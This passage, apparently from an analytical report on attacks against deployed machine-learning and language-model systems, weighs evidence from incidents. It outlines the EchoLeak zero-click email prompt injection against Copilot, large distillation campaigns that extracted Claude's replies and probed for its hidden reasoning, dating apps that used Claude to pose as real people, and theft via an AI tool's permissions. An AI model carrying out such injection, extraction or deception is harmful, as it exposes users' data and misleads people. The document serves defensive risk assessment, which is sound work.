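A more basic problem is that the average treats the shares as fixed, when attackers can obtain data. The average can therefore rise without any change to the model or its defences. If half of the attackers with no data found a suitable collection of public complaints, the shares would become 0.05, 0.65 and 0.30, and the average would rise to 0.33. If somebody posted the firm's old tickets online, every attacker could have exact examples, and the average would equal the worst case of 0.8.

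How many attackers would try to get such data depends on what they stand to gain. In the earlier example, a message that worked from 100 customer accounts brought in $4,000. Moving from no data to related data raises that attacker's chance of success by 0.3, which is worth 0.3 × $4,000 = $1,200. Moving from related data to exact examples is worth another $1,600. If a stolen archive of tickets costs $500, a well-organised fraudster will buy it, but someone who wants a single $40 refund will not.

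Attackers with better data may also try more often because they succeed more often. If attackers with exact examples each made ten times as many attempts as any other attacker, about 41% of all attempts would succeed, with the same mix of attackers as in the table.

A firm can measure the success rates in the table, but the shares are guesses, because the survey by Grosse and colleagues covered what outsiders could access, not what data attackers already had. It would therefore make sense for the firm to record the three success rates separately and recalculate the average whenever the guesses change, for instance after a data breach or when a support agent leaves with a laptop.

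## Reported attacks on deployed systems

Incidents are the only evidence of what attackers have done, since tests can only show a firm what a well-informed attacker could do. Researchers carried out many of the reported "real-world" attacks on machine learning, so these need to be separated from attacks by others.

### An audit of eight cases

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argued that most companies can do without robust models, meaning models trained to withstand deliberately altered inputs. Such training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation, and it usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. In the version they published in 2025, Raff and colleagues rate the threats to an average company like this:

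| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Extracting the model or its data | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

An attack rated realistic has a reasonable chance of success. A solvable attack could work, but the company has good defences that don't depend on a robust model. An unrealistic attack is unlikely to work unless the company is negligent, and an impractical one needs information that would cost the attacker too much. The researchers based these ratings on judgement, not measurements.

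They consider white-box attacks impractical partly because anyone with that much access has easier options. Someone who could secretly alter a hospital scan to make a classifier miss a cancer could more easily change the patient's record. An intruder who got far enough into the accounting firm's systems to copy a model could probably approve refunds directly.

Raff and colleagues examined eight supposedly real-world cases, most of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Three were academic experiments on a translation service, a face-recognition system and a voice-recognition system. Three more were flaws in an antivirus product, a spam filter and a face-recognition service that had left its code and training data exposed. Outsiders reported these flaws to the companies concerned.

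Only two of the eight reported cases were neither experiments nor disclosures. In 2011 Google accused Microsoft's Bing of copying its search results, which Microsoft denied. In China, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a government tax office's face recognition, and obtained $77 million by fraud. Neither case required access to a model's weights or gradients.

A white-box attacker is realistic when the attacker can get a copy of the model, as in the antivirus case. Cylance sold its detector to home users, so anyone could take the program apart. An attacker could do the same with a product that runs an open-weight model on the customer's own laptop.

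Raff and colleagues left out cases that relied on human effort alone, such as when Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write racist posts. This made sense for a study of automated attacks, but for language models the same rule would exclude every handwritten jailbreak. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, people did at least as well as automated search.

### Applying the audit to language models

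Raff and colleagues support their advice with a calculation. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost through robust training. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. If an attack costs the company as much as an ordinary mistake, robust training breaks even when z = pA. With 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, the break-even loss is 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

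When the costs differ, the same reasoning gives

z = c_a pA / (c_n(1 − p) + c_a p)

where c_a is the cost of a successful attack and c_n the cost of an ordinary mistake. Suppose five of the accounting firm's 5,000 weekly tickets are attempts at fraud, each worth $40, and a misfiled ticket wastes $2 of staff time. With 95% accuracy, the firm could then give up about 1.9 percentage points, compared with 0.1 if the costs were equal. It would also have to pay for the training.

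The calculation assumes that the firm can get a model that handles attacks as well as it handles ordinary tickets. Rando and colleagues found that no such language model exists, which strengthens the case for looking for protection outside the model. A refund limit, for example, does not reduce the model's accuracy.

Some of the other recommended protections work less well for language models. Raff and colleagues suggest making access harder, for instance by requiring a credit card, but an attacker using indirect prompt injection isn't the customer and needs no account. Against poisoning, they suggest using digital signatures to detect changes to training examples or their labels. A signature on a support ticket would show that nobody had altered it since it arrived, which is little help if the attacker wrote the ticket. Raff and colleagues accept that attackers could still poison data at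 its source.

They also make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models other businesses build on. The last group includes every major provider of language models. Their conclusion therefore applies better to the accounting firm than to the provider the firm depends on.

### EchoLeak, a disclosed flaw

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can draw on a company's emails and documents. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral describe a flaw that would have let an outsider extract such data by sending one email. The attacker needed no login, and the recipient did not have to click on anything. However, the email had to get past several protections, including Microsoft's classifier for detecting prompt injections.

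This attacker needed an email address to write to and some knowledge of how Copilot treats incoming mail, but not the model's weights. The target would have sent no feedback, but anyone with a Copilot subscription could have practised on their own mailbox.

The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives the flaw's severity score as 9.3 out of 10. By June 2025, when the article appeared, Microsoft had fixed the flaw and there was no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously, though that conclusion depends largely on records that outsiders cannot inspect.

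Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind in a production system. The exploit worked, but it has no known victim. Raff and colleagues would have classed it as a flaw disclosed to the company. EchoLeak is strong evidence that an outsider without the weights could have stolen data, but it doesn't show how often outsiders try.

There is also some evidence of malicious prompt injection. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026, lists it among the methods of opportunistic hackers. The targets it mentions are installations of LiteLLM and OpenClaw, two programs that connect language models to other software.

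### Copying models through their APIs

The largest reported attacks on proprietary models are attempts to copy their capabilities through distillation, which means training one model on another model's replies. Developers routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic and its American rivals forbid competitors to train on their models' replies.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its September report described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five of them:

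| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges Anthropic observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | At least 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | At least 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

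The companies wanted to copy Claude's abilities in reasoning, programming and tool use. According to Anthropic, they worked entirely from the model's output, including reasoning that was meant to stay hidden. One company tried more than 12,000 differently designed requests to find which would reveal that reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful methods in a larger campaign. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone had Claude's weights, and the companies needed gradients only to train their own models.

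Limiting queries per account is weak protection against campaigns like these. The 16 million exchanges reported in February come to about 670 per account. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or at most about 860 per account. The accounting firm's assistant handles about 700 tickets a day, so a limit low enough to stop Alibaba's accounts would come close to blocking the firm too. A provider has to recognise that thousands of accounts are part of the same campaign.

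Some copiers did not have to query the model. SenseTime, another of the seven companies, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and Anthropic says MiniMax set up its own resale service through a shell company. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers such purchases harder to stop than direct attacks.

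The companies also had well-matched data. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi sent their own users' conversations to Claude, and these were samples of the tasks they wanted their models to do better. The rival could use its archive of complaints the same way against the accounting firm's assistant, if it could get enough replies.

Raff and colleagues had called this kind of model theft unrealistic. They thought a competitor would find it easier to build its own model, and that a copy would always lag behind the original. They calculated that copying a translation service with over 100 languages would mean repeating the attack more than 5,000 times, and saw little reason to do so. The Chinese developers did build their own models, and used copying to improve them. For a company that already has the staff and computers to train a model, collecting 151 million exchanges may be worth the effort. The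 original argument still holds for the accounting firm's ticket sorter, which few people would want to copy.

### How good the evidence of copying is

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic also has a commercial interest and uses the campaigns to argue for restricting chip exports to China.

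The US government supports the main accusation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, names six companies, five of which also appear in Anthropic's report from the same month. But some of its details are odd. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, although neither had been released by then. The agencies also claim that Moonshot took significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5, whereas Anthropic says that Moonshot's campaigns targeted the Opus models and that Zhipu was the company that tried Fable and gave up.

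The Chinese side disputes how the activity is characterized. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes Tian Feng, who calls distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back China's technology. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. Fortune (2026) also describes uncertainty about the line between fraud and normal industry practice. But the widespread use of distillation does not explain the thousands of accounts under false names.

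Counting exchanges doesn't show how much the copied replies improved any model, or whether they made other attacks easier. Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks transfer better from a model that has learned to imitate the target. If a developer trains a model on Claude's replies and then publishes the weights, attackers may get a better surrogate for Claude without querying Claude themselves.

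### Fraud with ordinary prompts

An attacker who wants to misuse a model may not need a jailbreak. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and presented AI characters to users as real people. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 characters talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude wrote about 2.36 million of the characters' messages.

The studio reached Claude through resellers that helped it avoid Anthropic's restrictions. It wrote a system prompt that looked like one for an ordinary role-playing app, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. Nobody reading a single exchange could have seen the deception or how the studio made money from it. A benchmark that sends one harmful request and grades the reply would miss this attack. The studio needed to know which requests would look harmless, and knowing the weights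 would have helped very little.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The next day, Binance's *Security Incident Update* suggested that the attacker had used an engineer's compromised laptop to reach a system where they could submit withdrawals. Binance had found no evidence that its wallet keys had leaked.

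A fuller account followed within days. The attackers used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and an AI tool belonging to Binance, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (Makhana Mornings, 2026) says the engineer had downloaded a malicious technical test during the supposed recruitment process. The attackers then moved between developers' devices until they reached the service that authorises wallet transactions.

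The attackers wanted money, and the AI tool was one step toward getting it. They needed access to a computer with the right permissions. The reported steps did not include stealing model weights or using gradients. Ori Segal, a security executive interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, considers the company's own AI tool the only new element and says the other steps needed no AI.

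Binance's account is preliminary and awaits independent review. It does not show that an AI planned or carried out the theft by itself, or how much harder the theft would have been without the tool, so the $6.3 billion is a poor measure of the damage attacks on language models can do. The case is better evidence of how intruders can exploit a tool's permissions. At the accounting firm, for example, an intruder who takes over a support worker's laptop could use the ticket assistant with that worker's authority.

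### Whether weights stay secret

Two incidents in 2026 involved leading laboratories, with no reported loss of weights. Researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, as eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (October 2026). They reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said no weights, source code or conversations were exposed. The incident belongs with the disclosed flaws because Cathedral was demonstrating a weakness, although the two companies disagree about whether Cathedral followed the rules for such research.

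The other incident involved an insider. On 9 October, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (October 2026). A recording of a meeting may reveal plans or passwords, but it would not contain the weights.

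Weights have leaked from smaller developers. In January 2024, Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. The customer already had a copy, so nobody had to break into Mistral's servers. No company appears to have confirmed the theft of a current leading model's weights.

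This is fairly good evidence that ordinary customers and criminals don't have such weights. Criminals would have reason to sell them, and a public copy would be hard to hide. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a spy agency would keep a stolen model to itself and the victim might never notice. Also, the statements about both 2026 incidents come from the companies that a theft would embarrass most.

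Criminals have found API keys, the credentials that let software use a paid model, easier to steal than model weights. Anthropic describes hackers linked to the ShinyHunters group who took keys from their victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key lets a thief use the model at the victim's expense, without the weights or the expensive computers needed to run them.

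### What incident records leave out

Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable and novel misuse it has found, rather than typical examples. They are useful for learning what attackers can do, but not for estimating how common each method is. Companies may also prefer to publish attacks they stopped, or ones that support a policy they favour. A provider that publishes nothing may have had fewer attacks, poorer detection or more cautious legal advice.

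Early reports can also change. Binance first put the amount frozen at about $3 billion, then a few days later at $2.85 billion, and it was still checking the second figure.

Attack reports leave out undetected attacks, and this bias especially affects evidence about gradient attacks. A provider can see a customer sending thousands of strange requests, but not an attacker computing gradients on a downloaded surrogate model before sending the finished attack once. Apruzzese and colleagues faced the same problem when they looked for gradient attacks among phishing pages.

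Suppose 100 attacks succeed, and ten of them began with gradients on a surrogate model. If the provider detects 10% of those ten and 60% of the other 90, it will find one gradient-based attack and 54 others. Gradient-based attacks would then make up under 2% of the recorded attacks, although their true share was 10%. Even a provider that detected all 100 might not recognise the ten, because a finished attack doesn't always show how the attacker made it.
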